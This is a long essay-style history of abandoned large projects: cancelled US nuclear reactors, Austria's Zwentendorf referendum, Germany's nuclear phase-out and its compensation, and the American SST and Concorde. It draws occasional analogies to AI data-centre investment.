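Utilities had spent about $10 billion on the 100 cancelled reactors, nearly 7% of all their spending on power-plant construction since 1972. They gave up the least advanced projects first. None of the 60 reactors they cancelled before 1980 had reached construction, and many did not have a site, so the early cancellations cost little. Projects that lost more than $50 million each account for $8.9 billion of the total, and only about $580 million of that came from projects cancelled before 1979.

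In 1983 the Energy Information Administration listed another 18 reactors that utilities might abandon, some of them more than 30% complete. Utilities eventually finished three of the 18. By December 1988 the country had 110 licensed reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity, according to the congressional auditor GAO. The last reactor finished in the twentieth century was Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee, which its owner ordered in 1970 and could not run until 1996. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, according to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998).

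Hartsville A1, also in Tennessee, shows how an owner could be right to stop even after spending a great deal. In 1972 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, expected the reactor to cost $350 million and open in 1979. By the end of 1981 it expected a cost of $3.8 billion and an opening in 1991. By the middle of 1982 it had spent $960 million, and the reactor was 44% complete. The remaining $2.8 billion was eight times the original estimate for the whole reactor, while prices in general had roughly doubled. The authority never finished the reactor.

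### Why the utilities stopped

Utilities and regulators gave more than one reason for most of the 100 cancellations. They cited lower forecasts of electricity demand for 52, trouble raising money for 44, and changing or uncertain regulation for 38. For 18 they said that another source of power, usually coal, had become cheaper, and for six that a state had refused permission. These tallies may be unreliable, because a utility that wanted its customers to pay for an abandoned plant had good reason to blame the economy or the regulators rather than its own mistakes.

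The fall in demand growth is the best documented of these causes. Electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment. Over ten years, demand doubles at the first rate but grows by less than a third at the second. Utilities that had ordered reactors for a doubling had far too many on the way, and even after the cancellations their spare capacity at peak demand rose from about 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982.

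Over the same years utilities cancelled only 39 units that burned coal, oil or gas, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Weak demand does not explain this difference. One reason for it is that, after inflation, a reactor due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as one completed in 1971, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. Reactors also took about 40% longer to build than coal plants, so a utility had to forecast demand further ahead and lost more money when the forecast was wrong.

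Rising interest rates made the delays more expensive. New bonds from a typical utility paid 4.7% in 1965 and 13.4% in 1980. After a ten-year project, a utility that had borrowed $100 million at the start and let the interest build up would owe $158 million at the 1965 rate and $352 million at the 1980 rate. Much of the increase in rates reflected inflation, which would also raise the price of the electricity. But regulators generally did not let a utility charge customers for a plant until it was running, so the company had to find the cash years before the plant earned any.

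Selling shares was little better, because by 1980 utility shares sold on average for about 70% of the value of the assets behind them. Suppose a utility has $1,000 of assets and 100 shares, or $10 of assets per share. It sells another 100 shares at $7 each to pay for a new plant, which leaves it with $1,700 of assets and 200 shares, or $8.50 per share. If regulators allow the same percentage profit on all assets, the old shareholders' earnings per share fall by 15%. Managers who cared about their shareholders therefore had a reason to stop building even when the plant would have been useful. The Energy Information Administration thought many of the cancelled reactors would have saved customers money by replacing plants that burned oil and gas.

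Publicly owned utilities had less trouble raising money, and they lost more per reactor. They were building only 12 of the 100 cancelled reactors, but six of those 12 account for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion. This is partly because the six were large projects cancelled late, in 1982. Their owners could borrow easily, so they kept building after many private companies had been forced to stop.

Regulation is the most disputed cause. The utilities complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, kept changing its requirements, so that they had to rebuild parts of plants already under construction. Critics blamed the industry. The Office of Technology Assessment partly supports the critics, noting that utilities had committed to building large reactors before anyone had completed one. When a fault was discovered, engineers had to correct it separately in dozens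 of plants, many with different designs.

Costs and construction times varied widely under the same federal rules. Duke Power finished its McGuire 2 reactor in North Carolina for $900 per kilowatt of capacity, less than a third of the figure for the Shoreham plant in New York. Reactors licensed after 1979 took between six and sixteen years to build. Wages, weather and local opposition varied too, but the Office of Technology Assessment attributed more of the difference in cost to the managers' experience and ability. Regulation probably made reactors more expensive everywhere and was ruinous mainly for companies that were already struggling to build them. No utility gave regulation as the only reason for a cancellation.

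### The accident and the protesters

Utilities had already cancelled at least 52 of the 100 reactors when, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. Annual orders had fallen from 28 in 1974 to four in 1975, and utilities placed their last order in 1978. Many people nevertheless remember the accident as the end of nuclear expansion in the United States.

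These dates show that the accident did not start the retreat. They are weaker evidence about the role of protest, because opponents had been active for years. Residents objected that Bell Station in New York, one of the first reactors to be cancelled, would warm Cayuga Lake. Environmentalists fought the use of the Hudson River to cool two more at Verplanck. A 1976 California law barred new reactor sites until the problem of nuclear waste had been solved, and utilities partly or wholly blamed it for the loss of four reactors. States refused to approve another six, so opponents or state governments played a direct part in 13 of the 100 cancellations. Even that figure overstates the effect of protest, since some of the states refused because they saw no need for the electricity.

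The public was not hostile either when orders collapsed. In 1976 California's voters rejected a measure that would have restricted nuclear plants more tightly than the law their legislature passed. Polls did not show a clear majority of Americans against building more plants until the early 1980s.

Protest could still matter indirectly, by causing delays during which the utility paid interest, or by persuading regulators to demand changes. This effect is hard to measure, but protest may have contributed to some of the 38 cancellations blamed on regulation. A year's delay added to the costs of a utility that needed the power, but it was more likely to lead to cancellation when demand was falling, because the utility had another year to notice that it didn't need the plant.

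The accident at Three Mile Island made the later cancellations more likely. The regulator issued no operating licences for ten months, and then licensed a plant only if there was an approved plan for evacuating the surrounding area. Investors also learned how much they could lose in a day. The clean-up was expected to cost the owner about $1 billion, of which insurance covered $300 million.

### How the losses were shared

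When a private utility abandoned a reactor, state regulators decided how much its customers would pay. Most often they let the company take about ten years to recover what it had spent, but allowed it no return on the unrecovered balance. A company that had lost $100 million would collect $10 million a year, without interest. It could also deduct the loss from its taxable income. The Energy Information Administration estimated that under this arrangement investors bore about 30% of the cost, customers 30% and taxpayers 40%.

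States differed widely in who paid for cancelled plants. New York let utilities recover their full costs from customers, including a return. Long Island Lighting recovered about $120 million for two reactors at Jamesport that it cancelled in 1980, according to the trade magazine POWER (2018). Oregon's regulator made shareholders take the loss because the state's voters had banned charging customers for property that was not in service.

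When a utility cancelled a nuclear plant, it could usually deduct the loss from its taxable income, and regulators let it recover part of the rest through customers' bills. Its investors bore less than a third of the cost, which made it easier for its managers to cancel. A technology company that abandoned a data centre could also deduct the loss, but the deduction would be worth less because the federal corporate tax rate has fallen from 46% in the early 1980s to 21% now. The company would also have no regulator to spread the rest over its customers' bills.

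### The Washington bonds

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities in Washington State, began building five reactors in the 1970s. By 1981 it expected them to cost about $24 billion, several times its first estimate. It had no shareholders and paid for the work by selling bonds. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, backed the bonds for the first three plants. Eighty-eight local utilities backed the bonds for plants 4 and 5 by promising to pay their share of the cost whether or not the plants ever produced electricity.

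In 1981, before the money ran out, voters tried to stop the borrowing by passing a measure that required their approval for new bonds. A federal appeals court struck it down because it interfered with existing contracts. The Supply System still cancelled plants 4 and 5 in January 1982, when they were about 25% and 17% complete and had cost $2.2 billion.

The 88 utilities now owed money for two plants that would never run, and many of their customers refused to accept the higher bills. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal power to promise these payments. A month later the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest default by a state or local borrower in American history. That April, the Energy Information Administration had written that public utilities would have to recover losses on cancelled plants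 from their customers, because a default could be disastrous for their future borrowing.

Most of the loss on plants 4 and 5 therefore fell on the bondholders, many of whom had bought the bonds as a safe investment for retirement. They sued the Supply System, its advisers and the banks that had sold the bonds, and by the end of the decade had won settlements of about $750 million, a third of what they had lent. Shareholders in Pacific Power and Light, a private company that owned a tenth of plant 5, lost a smaller sum. The company could not pass the cost on to customers in Oregon or Wyoming.

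The bondholders for plants 1 and 3 were repaid, although the Supply System never finished those plants either. Plant 1 was 60% complete and had cost $2.1 billion when work stopped. The federal agency's backing remained in force, so its customers across the Northwest paid through their electricity bills. Only plant 2 opened, in 1984.

The promise that failed was as strict on paper as the take-or-pay clauses in the hyperscalers' energy contracts. It failed because it was made by public bodies, which can do only what the law allows. A technology company is unlikely to persuade a court that it had no power to buy electricity, but a supplier whose customer is a town or a public utility may have a weaker contract than it thinks.

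### Shoreham

Shoreham was a single reactor on the north shore of Long Island, about 60 miles east of New York City. Long Island Lighting announced it in the 1960s at under $100 million and finished it in the mid-1980s for more than $5 billion. By then nearly all the money had been spent and the fuel was cheap, so an ordinary comparison of future costs and returns favoured running it.

The company could not operate the plant without a federal licence, and after Three Mile Island the licence depended on an evacuation plan. In 1983 Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded that no plan could get people off Long Island safely and refused to take part in one. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic, and spent years in court over whether they had the authority to do that. Meanwhile the reactor ran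 only for tests at low power.

The federal regulator eventually changed its rules so that a county's refusal could no longer block a plant on its own, and it gave Shoreham a full licence in April 1989. But in a settlement with the state that February, the company had already agreed to sell the plant for one dollar to a public authority that would dismantle it. In return, the state would allow a series of electricity price increases, which rescued the company from near bankruptcy.

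Shareholders paid part of the cost. State regulators had ruled that about $1.4 billion of it resulted from bad management and could not be charged to customers, and the company paid no dividend on its ordinary shares for about five years. Customers paid most of the rest, roughly $4 billion over decades, and Long Island's electricity became some of the most expensive in the country. Taxpayers contributed through the company's tax deductions, and the bondholders were repaid, unlike those in Washington State.

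Shoreham is the strongest American case for the power of protest, because opponents stopped a finished plant that its owner wanted to run. They had two advantages that most protesters lack. The county government controlled something the plant legally needed, and the state could offer the owner a way out of the project at its customers' expense. Neither would have helped much alone, because the county's refusal delayed the plant for six years without closing it, and a company with a clear path to a licence would have had little reason to sell for a dollar.

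### V.C. Summer

American utilities tried again in the 2000s. In 2013 South Carolina Electric & Gas and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper began building two reactors at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors and was responsible for building them, went bankrupt in March 2017, and that July the owners abandoned the project after spending about $9 billion. Customers were already paying for the reactors, because a state law let South Carolina Electric & Gas charge for them during construction. Courts later convicted executives of crimes connected with the project, as RTTNews' *Santee Cooper Picks Brookfield to Revive Abandoned VC Summer Nuclear Project* notes.

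South Carolina Electric & Gas transferred its share to its partner, the state utility Santee Cooper, which looked after the equipment for eight years. Santee Cooper offered the unfinished reactors for sale in 2025 and received 70 expressions of interest and 15 formal proposals. RTTNews links that interest to growing demand for electricity from AI data centres. In October the utility chose Brookfield Asset Management, a Canadian investment company, whose plan requires no money from electricity customers, according to Nuclear News' *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project* (2025).

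Under terms that Santee Cooper approved in December 2025, Brookfield would pay the utility $2.7 billion in cash if the project goes ahead, and Santee Cooper would aim to keep a quarter of the finished reactors. The cash is less than a third of what the original owners spent. Brookfield does not have to earn back the other $6 billion or so, but under the sunk-cost rule, the original owners would not have had to either. The difference since 2017 is the expected value of the electricity, and perhaps Brookfield's confidence that it can control the cost of finishing.

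The revival is still only a plan. Santee Cooper reports that Brookfield has met its first milestones and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2028 whether to commit its capital. If it does, construction could begin then. World Nuclear News' *Brookfield and The Nuclear Company target VC Summer project* adds that the project still needs regulatory approval. The original federal licences ended in 2019, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* does not list the site among current holders.

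The owners of V.C. Summer have something to sell because they stopped work and kept the equipment in good condition. New York made sure nobody could do the same at Shoreham, where workers had finished dismantling the reactor by 1994. In South Carolina, Santee Cooper's customers are still paying for the first attempt to build the V.C. Summer reactors. The 2017 halt will last only until an investor decides that the electricity is worth the cost of finishing them.

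## Nuclear plants stopped by voters and governments in Austria and Germany

Most American utilities that gave up reactors no longer expected them to be profitable. In Austria and Germany, voters and governments stopped plants that the owners still wanted to run. In 1978, Austrian voters kept a finished reactor from opening. German governments closed the country's whole nuclear power industry between 2002 and 2023 and paid the owners about €2.4 billion, a small part of what they had asked for.

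### A finished reactor at Zwentendorf

Austria's main parties, unions and employers supported nuclear power in the 1960s with little disagreement. In 1972 a group of electricity companies owned by the federal and provincial governments began building a reactor of about 700 megawatts at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres from Vienna. They expected it to supply about a tenth of the country's electricity. Surveys from the early 1970s, cited in Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, found that more than half of people in the region were in favour and over 30% were indifferent.

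Opposition grew out of local campaigns. In Vorarlberg, Austria's westernmost province, about 20,000 people marched against a planned Swiss plant just across the border. Campaigners near Linz delayed a second Austrian plant until its planners dropped it. In the autumn of 1976 the government organised public debates with experts because it believed people opposed nuclear power because they knew too little about it. Opponents filled the halls, and the national press reported what they said. By January 1978 opposition was intense. Activists discovered plans to deliver the reactor's fuel secretly, and helicopters had to bring it in.

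When the government called a referendum that June, the plant was complete and had all its permits. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE recalls in *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* that the other side's strongest argument was "We can't waste all that money!" Taken literally, this is the sunk cost fallacy, but supporters could fairly have said that Austria could now get a tenth of its electricity by paying only for fuel, staff, waste disposal and eventual dismantling. Opponents had to persuade voters that running the plant was too dangerous even at that price, not just that Austria should never have built it.

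### How the vote became one on Chancellor Kreisky

The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had a majority of three in parliament and could have opened the plant without a referendum. He did not want his party to take the blame alone for a project that both large parties had started, so he asked the conservative People's Party to vote for it too. Most of that party favoured nuclear power, and its industrial wing pressed for the plant. But Sweden's conservative opposition had campaigned on the issue in 1976 and won, and the Austrian conservatives hoped to do the same. In the summer of 1978 their leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks. The party now supported nuclear power in principle but said the safety questions remained open. Kreisky then turned to a referendum, which he expected to win, according to NPP Zwentendorf's *Before the Referendum*.

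Shortly before the vote, as the polls weakened, Kreisky told reporters, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign." He probably meant to bring out his own supporters. According to the House of Austrian History's page *1974–1978*, the remark also made members of the People's Party campaign harder against the plant. A conservative who liked nuclear power could now vote against the plant to get rid of the chancellor.

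On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.5% to 49.5%. Turnout was 64%. If about 15,000 of the 3.2 million voters had switched from no to yes, the plant would have opened.

The margin was so small that almost any influence could have decided the result. Bayer gives most weight to the People's Party, which told its supporters to follow their conscience. Many voters in its strongholds stayed at home, and its nuclear supporters had no party position to motivate them to vote. The regional results suggest that the protest movement also mattered. Vorarlberg, with its earlier campaign and a leading newspaper that had opposed nuclear power for years, voted 84% against, while Vienna voted 55% in favour. Bayer concludes that party leaders did more than protesters to turn Austria against nuclear power. That is consistent with the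 timing, but the People's Party would have had little to gain from changing its position if protesters had not first made nuclear power a political issue.

### What happened to the plant

In December 1978 parliament unanimously banned generating electricity from nuclear fission. Kreisky stayed in office, and the following May his party won its best result since the war.

The owners mothballed the reactor in case the ban was lifted. Opinion moved in favour of opening the plant, and in 1980 the unions organised a petition for it. Politicians on both sides had said that only another referendum could lift the ban. In March 1985 Kreisky's successor, Fred Sinowatz, tried to arrange one and failed, and the owners agreed to wind up the company that same month. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 ended the debate over opening the plant, and in 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution.

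Construction had cost about 5.2 billion schillings, which The Press' *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* (1978) gave as $425 million. The final bill, including upkeep and liquidation, was 14 billion schillings (€1.02 billion), according to NPP Zwentendorf's *After the Referendum*. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because they mix the prices of different years and may treat interest differently, but seven years of keeping the plant ready to open must have added a good deal to the loss. Because public companies owned the plant, Austrians bore that loss as taxpayers and electricity customers, and no private investor sued.

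The owners sold the fuel rods and some of the parts. A coal- and gas-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr took over the reactor's intended role. The regional utility EVN bought the site in 2005. The reactor still stands there and has never produced power.

### Germany's exit, reversal and second exit

German utilities opened their first reactors in the 1960s and their last in 1989. By 2010 nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. Protests began in the 1970s, and in 1975 more than 28,000 people occupied the site of a reactor planned at Wyhl, in the south-west. The utility never built it. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) recounts how fallout from Chernobyl spread the opposition to much of the country. The Green Party, which had grown partly out of these protests, entered the national government in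 1998 as the junior partner of Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats.

Schröder's government negotiated an exit from nuclear power with the plants' owners, and parliament made it law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and let each existing one generate a fixed amount of further electricity, based on about 32 years of operation. Owners could transfer an old reactor's allowance to a newer one. The law set no closing dates, since each reactor had to close when its allowance ran out. Most people expected the last plant to shut in the early 2020s.

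In the autumn of 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011, less than five months after parliament voted for the extension, a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan and three reactor cores melted. About 250,000 Germans demonstrated over the following weeks, and the Greens won the leadership of a state government for the first time, in Baden-Württemberg. Merkel ordered eight of the 17 German reactors to shut for three months, and none of the eight reopened. The trade outlet World Nuclear News, in *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016), complains that she gave the order without independent advice on the reactors' safety. That summer parliament cancelled the extension and gave every reactor a closing date, the last at the end of 2022.

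The owners closed six more reactors between 2015 and 2021. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then caused a gas shortage, and the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023. A 2015 survey had found that 81% of residents favoured the exit, but by the time of the final closures most Germans opposed them. However, the owners had spent years reducing their staff and fuel stocks to meet the deadline, and the Greens, who were again in government, refused a longer delay.

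### What the owners could claim

The owners challenged the 2011 law in court, arguing that the state had expropriated them. Their claims totaled about €19 billion, according to press figures in Clean Energy Wire. On 6 December 2016, Germany's highest court disagreed with them on most points in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016).

Under German law, the state expropriates an owner only if it takes the property for itself or for someone else. Parliament had restricted how the owners could use their reactors, but nobody had acquired them, so this was not expropriation. Such a restriction requires compensation only if it would otherwise burden the owner unreasonably. The judges gave parliament particularly wide discretion over nuclear plants because the plants affect the public so strongly. They also held that parliament could respond to Fukushima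 even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors, because a change in the public's willingness to accept a high-risk technology could count as a reason.

The judges then considered each loss separately.

| What the owners lost | Compensation | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 extra years per reactor, granted in 2010 | None | The extension was a political gift, and the owners had had only months to adapt to it |
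| Allowances from 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use | Required | The allowances were themselves compensation for the first exit, and rival companies could use theirs in full |
| Investments made between October 2010 and March 2011 because of the extension | Required | Parliament had encouraged the owners to invest |

The extra years were by far the largest loss. The 17 reactors had a capacity of about 20.5 gigawatts, so running 85% of the time for 12 more years would have generated about 1,800 terawatt-hours. The government later paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour of unusable allowance, and at that price the extra years would have cost it about €60 billion. This estimate is high, because much of the income would have come decades later and the oldest reactors had received shorter extensions. But it shows roughly how much the state saved by reversing the extension within months.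 If the owners had spent ten years rebuilding their plants around the extension, the court might well have ruled differently.

Parliament could also have avoided most of the compensation it owed. RWE and Vattenfall had too little running time, while some other owners had more than they needed. The judges noted that closing the plants in a different order could have solved this without delaying the exit.

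The government's first attempt to compensate the companies failed. A 2018 law required them to try to sell their spare allowances to competitors before claiming compensation, without knowing which terms they would have to accept. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020), the judges found this unreasonable. They also found that the law had never taken effect, because it depended on a binding decision from the European Commission and the government had received only an informal letter.

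In March 2021 the government and the four owners agreed on a settlement, which the federal environment ministry summarized in *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. Vattenfall received €1,425 million and RWE €860 million for the lost allowances. EnBW received €80 million, E.ON €42.5 million and RWE €20 million for devalued investments. The total was €2,427.5 million, about an eighth of the €19 billion and roughly 4% of the hypothetical €60 billion.

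The €860 million that taxpayers paid RWE in 2021 was for the allowance of Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that had not run since 1988. RWE had obtained that allowance in the first exit by withdrawing a licence application and dropping a damages claim against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, part of a dispute that began in the 1980s.

The government lost more money through a separate mistake, a tax on nuclear fuel that ran from 2011 to 2016. In 2017 the court declared the tax void because the federal government had no power to create it, as Energy and Climate Law reports in *Second Win For the Nuclear Industry in Germany Shatters Legal Design* (2017). The government had to repay about €6 billion.

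### Vattenfall's arbitration

Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, so it could also sue as a foreign investor. The Energy Charter Treaty let foreign energy investors take a government to private arbitrators instead of its national courts. In 2012 Vattenfall brought a claim over its shares in the Krümmel and Brunsbüttel reactors, which UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* lists at €4.7 billion. Technical faults had kept both reactors idle for most of the time since 2007.

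Germany argued that the arbitrators had no authority over a dispute between a European Union country and an investor from another. The arbitrators rejected this in 2018. According to DW, the government was then planning to pay Vattenfall and RWE at most a few billion euros in total. By October 2020 it had spent €21.7 million on lawyers, experts and fees (Appunn, 2020, *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government's nuclear phase-out*).

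The 2021 settlement ended this case and all the others, so the arbitrators never decided whether Germany owed anything. Vattenfall received 30% of its claim from the government and another €181 million from E.ON for allowances. The threat of a larger award may have made the government more willing to settle, but it had to pay for the lost allowances anyway, and it paid RWE the same price per megawatt-hour without arbitration.

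### The cost in coal and air pollution

The payments to owners were probably a small part of what the exit cost. Jarvis and colleagues used hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to estimate how much each German power plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2020 working paper put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) reports 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies a value of nearly $8 million per death. The peer-reviewed version lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but even the lowest estimate for a single year is more than the whole settlement with the owners.

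Some of the figures seem to contradict this account. German coal plants generated about as much in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled. Germany also exported more electricity than before. Defenders of the exit can therefore say that renewables replaced the reactors.

Both sides can cite the same figures to support their case. Suppose a country gets 25 units of electricity from nuclear plants, 15 from renewables and 60 from coal and gas. It closes reactors that supply 10 units, renewables grow by 10, and coal and gas stay at 60. The effect of the closures depends on how much renewables would have grown without them. If renewables would have grown by 10 anyway, keeping the reactors would have cut coal and gas to 50, so the closures left the country using 10 more units of coal and gas power than it otherwise would have. If half of the growth happened only because the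 reactors were closing, keeping them would have cut coal and gas to 55, and the difference is 5 units.

Jarvis and colleagues assume that renewables would have grown just as much without the nuclear exit, so their estimate is too high if the exit sped up the construction of wind and solar plants. Kharecha and Sato, in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, found that record renewable output and steady or falling energy use limited the rise in German carbon emissions after Fukushima. But they too concluded that Germany could have avoided many deaths by closing coal and gas plants first. The two studies therefore disagree less about the harm than the public debate suggests.

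The closures also lowered the risk of accidents and reduced radioactive waste. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident considerably to prefer the closures. That calculation is less certain than the one for coal smoke, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to give a reliable average. A voter who cared most about avoiding the worst case could accept every figure in the study and still want the reactors closed.

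### Why the exits succeeded

A single national vote in Austria and an act of parliament in Germany were each enough to bind every nuclear plant in the country. Opponents of American reactors had to fight county by county and state by state, and a victory in one place had no effect on reactors in the next.

The protesters also needed a political party with something to gain. In Austria, an opposition party saw a chance to defeat the government. German opponents of nuclear power had their own party, which could make closing the reactors a condition of joining a coalition. Party support seems to have mattered more than the size of the demonstrations, since Germans protested in large numbers for two decades before any government agreed to close the reactors.

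Austria voted before Three Mile Island, and Germany adopted its first nuclear exit nine years before Fukushima, so an accident was less essential than it appears. The accidents mainly stopped politicians' attempts to reverse these decisions. Without Chernobyl, Austria might have held a second referendum, and without Fukushima, German reactors would probably have run into the 2030s.

Austria and Germany could manage without the nuclear plants because other plants could supply the electricity. Austria had hydropower and later the Dürnrohr power station. *Green governments* (2020) points out that Germany could shut eight reactors almost at once because its grid is well connected to those of its neighbours.

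Germany could also afford to pay, as €2.4 billion was less than 1% of federal spending in 2021. The sum was small partly because the first exit had given the owners about two decades' notice, and most of the reactors had run for 30 years or more when they closed. Zwentendorf's owners, by contrast, never earned anything from their plant. AI chips wear out much sooner than reactors, so a few years' notice from a government could give data-centre owners a comparable chance to use up their chips.

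## The American supersonic airliner and Concorde

Supporters of supersonic airliners feared that a rival country would profit if their own gave up. Nobody expected this when Austria gave up its reactor. In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union, and a partnership of Britain and France each set out to build a passenger aircraft that flew faster than sound, partly because the others were doing so. The US Congress stopped the American project in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. The British government wanted to leave the Anglo-French project, Concorde, as early as 1964, but was still in it when the aircraft entered service in 1976.

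### What Congress was paying for

At the end of 1966 the federal government chose Boeing to build the Supersonic Transport, or SST, and paid about 90% of the development cost. The aircraft was designed to carry up to 300 passengers at 1,800 miles an hour, while Concorde carried about 100 and was a quarter slower. Boeing's first design had wings that swung back in flight, but these proved too heavy and complex, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State. Boeing switched to fixed wings in 1968.

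By March 1971 the government had spent about $864 million over seven years, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*. Boeing had a full-size mock-up and was working on two prototypes, but had nothing that could fly. Concorde and the Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 had both been flying for about two years.

Congress had agreed to pay only for prototypes of the American airliner, and it voted on the money each year, which gave opponents regular chances to stop the project. The government also had not promised a foreign partner that it would finish.

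### The campaign against the SST

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by having military jets make 1,253 of these sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and campaigned through newspaper advertisements.

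The sonic boom also threatened sales. If governments banned supersonic flight over land, airlines could use the aircraft's speed only on ocean routes and would buy far fewer. The US government planned to recover its money through royalties by the time Boeing had sold 300 aircraft. That plan was hard to believe if the SST could not cross the United States at full speed.

Economists with very different views, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, opposed the subsidy. Friedman argued that if the aircraft was worth building, Boeing would find it profitable to build without public money. Supporters could reply that private investors often neglect research that also benefits other companies. But that argument would better support funding research on engines or materials than funding a particular airliner.

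Concern about the ozone layer came late in the debate. In March 1971 the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told a House committee that exhaust from a fleet of SSTs might thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. The chemist Harold Johnston did not publish his more alarming calculation, about nitrogen oxides, until that August. Noise and cost had turned many members of Congress against the project before either man's work was widely known.

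### The votes of 1971

The Senate rejected the SST's funding in December 1970, but a compromise with the House kept the project going until the end of March 1971. On 18 March the House, which had supported the SST the year before, voted 218 to 204 against further funding, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*. The House had just begun to record how each member voted on amendments of this kind, so members could no longer support an unpopular project unnoticed.

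President Nixon then telephoned wavering senators. According to Time's *How the SST Died*, supporters counted 47 votes for the aircraft and 49 against, with two senators undecided. If both had voted for it, the vice president could have broken the tie. But on 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, a result that three senators could have reversed by switching sides.

Supporters said stopping would cost jobs, waste what the government had spent and leave the market to Europe and the Soviet Union. Nixon also appealed to national tradition in his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, praising America's willingness "to explore the unknown, to maintain technological leadership". He promised not to start production until the environmental concerns had been settled.

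That promise made the argument about wasted money more respectable. Much of the cost of the prototypes was already sunk, and finishing them would have shown how noisy the aircraft was and how much fuel it burned, so Congress could have decided about production with better information. But a prototype could not have removed the sonic boom, and having thousands of workers and a flying aircraft would have made the next decision harder.

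The supporters tried again in May, and on the 12th the House voted 201 to 195 to resume funding, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51* records. Boeing's chairman, William Allen, then said a restart would cost $500 million to $1 billion. A week later the Senate rejected the revival by 58 to 37, a much wider margin than in March. It then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and the airlines that had invested, according to Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971).

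Halting a project can make it harder to restart. After work on the American airliner stopped, Boeing laid off 7,500 people, and within two months the cost of finishing the plane had gone up.

### A treaty without an exit

British engineers recommended a supersonic airliner in 1959. A Cabinet committee studied the idea in 1962 and concluded that the usual expectation of a profit could not justify it. The manufacturers wanted public money to cover almost all the development cost, and the state airline BOAC would take part only if the government carried the risk. Ministers went ahead anyway to gain national prestige, support the aircraft industry and improve Britain's chances of joining the European Common Market. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) draws together Cabinet papers and the recollections of people involved. One official remembered Prime Minister Harold Macmillan ending the discussion by refusing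 to let President de Gaulle build the aircraft alone.

Britain and France signed an agreement on 29 November 1962 to design and produce a supersonic airliner. The seven short articles of *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (UK Treaty Series, 1963) committed the two governments to share the work, spending and sales income equally. They set no limit on the cost and no terms for either government to withdraw. The July draft had covered only further studies, with British spending limited to £50,000.

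Several of Owen's witnesses said an exit clause was left out deliberately. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had done most of the negotiating, told Christopher Benjamin, an official in his office, that nobody could begin such a large project with France by assuming it would stop. A government lawyer heard that the British wanted to prevent the French from backing out. Aubrey Jones, who had first proposed the partnership in 1959, admitted he had hoped a joint project would be harder for Britain's own finance ministry to cancel.

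### The attempt to cancel in 1964

Labour won the October 1964 election and inherited a large trade deficit. Within days senior ministers decided to cancel Concorde. Roy Jenkins, the new aviation minister, learned of the decision on his third day in office and went to Paris to explain it.

The government then discovered a legal problem, because the agreement was a full international treaty rather than a commercial contract (Johnman and Lynch, 2002, *A Treaty too Far?*). The government's lawyers advised that France could sue in the International Court of Justice and would win, perhaps receiving £200 million, more than the whole project had been expected to cost two years earlier. In January 1965 Jenkins told Parliament that Britain would honour the treaty, although it still had doubts about the economics.

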